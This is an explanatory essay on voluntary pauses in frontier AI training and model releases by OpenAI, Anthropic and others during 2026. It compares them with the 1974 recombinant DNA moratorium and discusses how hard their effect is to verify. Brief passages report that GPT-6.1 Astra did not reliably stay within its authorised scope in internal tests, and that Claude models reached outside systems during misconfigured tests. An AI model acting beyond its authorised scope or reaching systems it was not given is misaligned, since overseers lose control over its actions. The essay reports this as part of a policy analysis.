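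In November, OpenAI wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", and gave no figure. The claim is plausible, because 11 days matter to companies that are only a few months apart, but nobody can calculate the loss without knowing what the idle chips would otherwise have produced.

Both pauses were much narrower than the one the 2023 letter asked for. OpenAI stopped because it had found a fault, and it resumed once it believed it had fixed the problem. It did not set a capability level that it would refuse to exceed, and it did not announce a general stop in pretraining, which gives a model less opportunity to act than reinforcement learning with tools does.

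### Models that developers held back

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report, says this was because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The delay for customers was short, since OpenAI released a better model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

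Anthropic held a model back for longer. Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had kept Mythos from general release from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." Even so, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos the day Anthropic announced it in April, according to Tech Trenches.

Outsiders can check whether a developer has withheld a model more easily than whether it has postponed a training run. METR tested an early version of Mythos, so independent researchers knew that it existed and how capable it was, and anyone could see that it was not on general sale. But withholding a model may do little to slow its developer. If the company's researchers can still use the model, it can help them build the next one while competitors and customers have no access to it.

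### Anthropic's postponed training run

Anthropic had already suspended certain cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks in the summer, after Claude models reached outside systems during misconfigured tests. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in September that such changes were a good first step. He thought both companies still lacked serious preventative controls, and he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of improvised decisions.

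Anthropic announced its next delay without attributing it to an incident. On 30 November, Amodei said the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He gave two main purposes, to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

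Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of one during testing. But it still released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so its customers would have noticed little slowdown.

In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur describes how the company is using the time. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The number of fixes is hard to interpret, because one serious flaw can matter more than thousands of minor ones. The staff transfers are better evidence of a real change, because they take experienced people away from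 making models more capable.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic waits 14 days before letting a new model help build the next one, which Amodei regards as a first small step towards a speed limit. Tech Trenches objects that nobody appears to check the 14 days, and that Amodei doesn't promise in his essay to publish a record of which jobs used the new model. Anthropic would also decide which jobs counted as safety research and were therefore exempt from the wait.

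### The stock-market filing

Anthropic had told investors about a delay five weeks before the essay. According to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, the company filed its public S-1 on 26 October. An American company must publish this document before selling shares on the stock market. In the risk section, Anthropic said it had "recently" decided to delay pretraining a new frontier base model "for more than a month" to guard against theft of its weights.

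NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* described this as a pause in training that had lasted more than a month. If this is the delay in Amodei's essay, that description is wrong, because the run was not due to start until November and Anthropic had postponed it, not paused it, by 26 October. The two accounts otherwise fit together well, although press reports of the filing mention only security, while the essay also mentions alignment.

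The filing makes it harder to believe that Anthropic invented the delay for the essay, because a company that misleads investors in a filing risks lawsuits and penalties. Even Tech Trenches, which is scornful of the announcement, accepts that Anthropic probably did move something. But the start date, the new date and the reasons all come from Anthropic's own documents. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to mention such delays to investors, because warning them about a risk gives the company some protection if they later lose money because of it.

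The gap might have occurred anyway. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and needed its chips for the later stages of their training. The unreleased November model on Anthropic's loss curve makes this plausible. A company with such a model might well spend the next six weeks on reinforcement learning and call the gap before its next pretraining run a delay. The curve doesn't show that this happened, and another commenter replies that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

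In the filing, Anthropic also warned investors that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its rivals. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will not otherwise limit the pace of frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. He also interprets recursive self-improvement as its core business plan. Postponing one run by six weeks is compatible with that plan, since Anthropic could still intend to automate its research as soon as it can do so securely.

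Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. The rise is poor evidence that the delay cost the company nothing. Investors had been able to read about the delay since October, before the shares began trading, so the price should already have included any expected loss. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

An outside evaluator could settle some of these doubts by comparing the original schedule with the company's chip use, but Anthropic's evaluators still lack the full access needed to do this.

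### What rivals released meanwhile

Competitors did not visibly stop for any of these pauses. During OpenAI's slowdown in August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model whose weights anyone can download, and xAI released Grok 4.6. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the two companies. A month later, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model because of safety and security concerns, though outsiders couldn't check that delay either (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

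Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause. Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed, but restricted access at first. By 18 November Google had released four Gemini 4 models, some of them in October, before Anthropic's postponed run was due to start. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed in the same month.

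A company that releases a model during an 11-day pause must have trained it before the pause began, and it probably set the release date before then too. So the releases don't show that rivals took advantage of the pauses or that they ignored the example. If Google had slowed a training run in response to OpenAI's pause, the effect would appear months later as a delayed release, and only Google would know it was delayed.

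An apparent lull at the frontier is also hard to interpret. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) observed in August that Anthropic and OpenAI had been holding models back and that their development seemed to have paused. He thought the companies might be frightened by what they saw, but he also listed less flattering explanations: they might want to shut out competitors or restrain spending before selling shares, or they might have run out of computing capacity. A company short of chips would be in an input stall but would have good reason to describe it as caution.

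### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists once voluntarily paused research at more than one institution. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium. The virus can cause tumours in rodents, and Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues warned that the bacteria might escape and infect people.

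In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in the journal Science, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. They also urged caution about inserting other animal DNA, but their requests did not cover most biological research.

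The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk. The riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into detailed guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them later, as experience suggested that the dangers were smaller than many had feared.

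Berg later wrote that scientists everywhere had observed the moratorium. The moratorium resembles the AI pauses in that leaders in the field raised the alarm, acted before there was any law, and used the time to design safeguards. But the biologists' letter named particular experiments, so a biologist could tell whether a planned experiment was covered. A developer in 2023 could not be sure in advance whether a new model would be "more powerful than GPT-4".

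The biologists had much less to lose by waiting than AI developers do. They competed for discoveries and prizes, but few companies yet depended on the technique, and no laboratory had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to equipment. Most of the biologists relied on public money, which a funding agency could withdraw. They also gained little from a forbidden experiment unless they published it, which would have revealed the breach, whereas an AI developer can sell the result while keeping its methods secret.

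Outsiders could not easily tell whether even biologists were complying. In 1977, a group at the University of California, San Francisco, put the insulin gene in a carrier that the National Institutes of Health had approved but not yet certified. The group destroyed the material, and the public learned of the breach only months later.

A state programme could escape notice for much longer. At about the time of the moratorium, the Soviet Union was building a secret organisation to apply modern genetics to weapons, as Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). Scientists who published could see that others who published were complying, but not what a military laboratory was doing. A pause among AI companies would have the same limit if a government ran its own training programme in secret.

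### Measuring the effect of a pause

The highest score on Epoch's index has recently risen by about 16 points a year, or about half a point in 11 days and just under 2 points in six weeks. It rises only when someone releases a better model, and one release can raise it by more than either amount. Even if every developer had stopped for 11 days in September, the index would probably not have shown it.

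Delaying one run can also set back a developer's progress by more or less than the length of the delay, so the dates of a pause don't show how much progress was lost. While Anthropic waits, its researchers can test methods in smaller runs and start in January with a better design, which may recover part of the six weeks. But its progress could be set back by more than six weeks if it loses customers, data or staff to a rival in the meantime.

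To estimate the effect of a pause, researchers would need to know what each company had planned before it decided to wait. Developers could give their training schedules to an outside evaluator, who would later compare them with records of chip use. The evaluator would also need the rivals' schedules, since one company's pause slows the field only if the others don't make up for it. No developer has announced such an arrangement.

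The existing cases are evidence against the claim that competition makes any pause impossible. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and released a stronger one within two months. Anthropic kept Mythos off general sale for four months and was still among the leaders in September. But both companies were near the front of the field, had money to spare, and chose when to stop and resume. Not counting OpenAI's hold on a single run, the longest training pause that either has reported ending lasted two weeks. Nobody has measured whether any of these pauses slowed the field.
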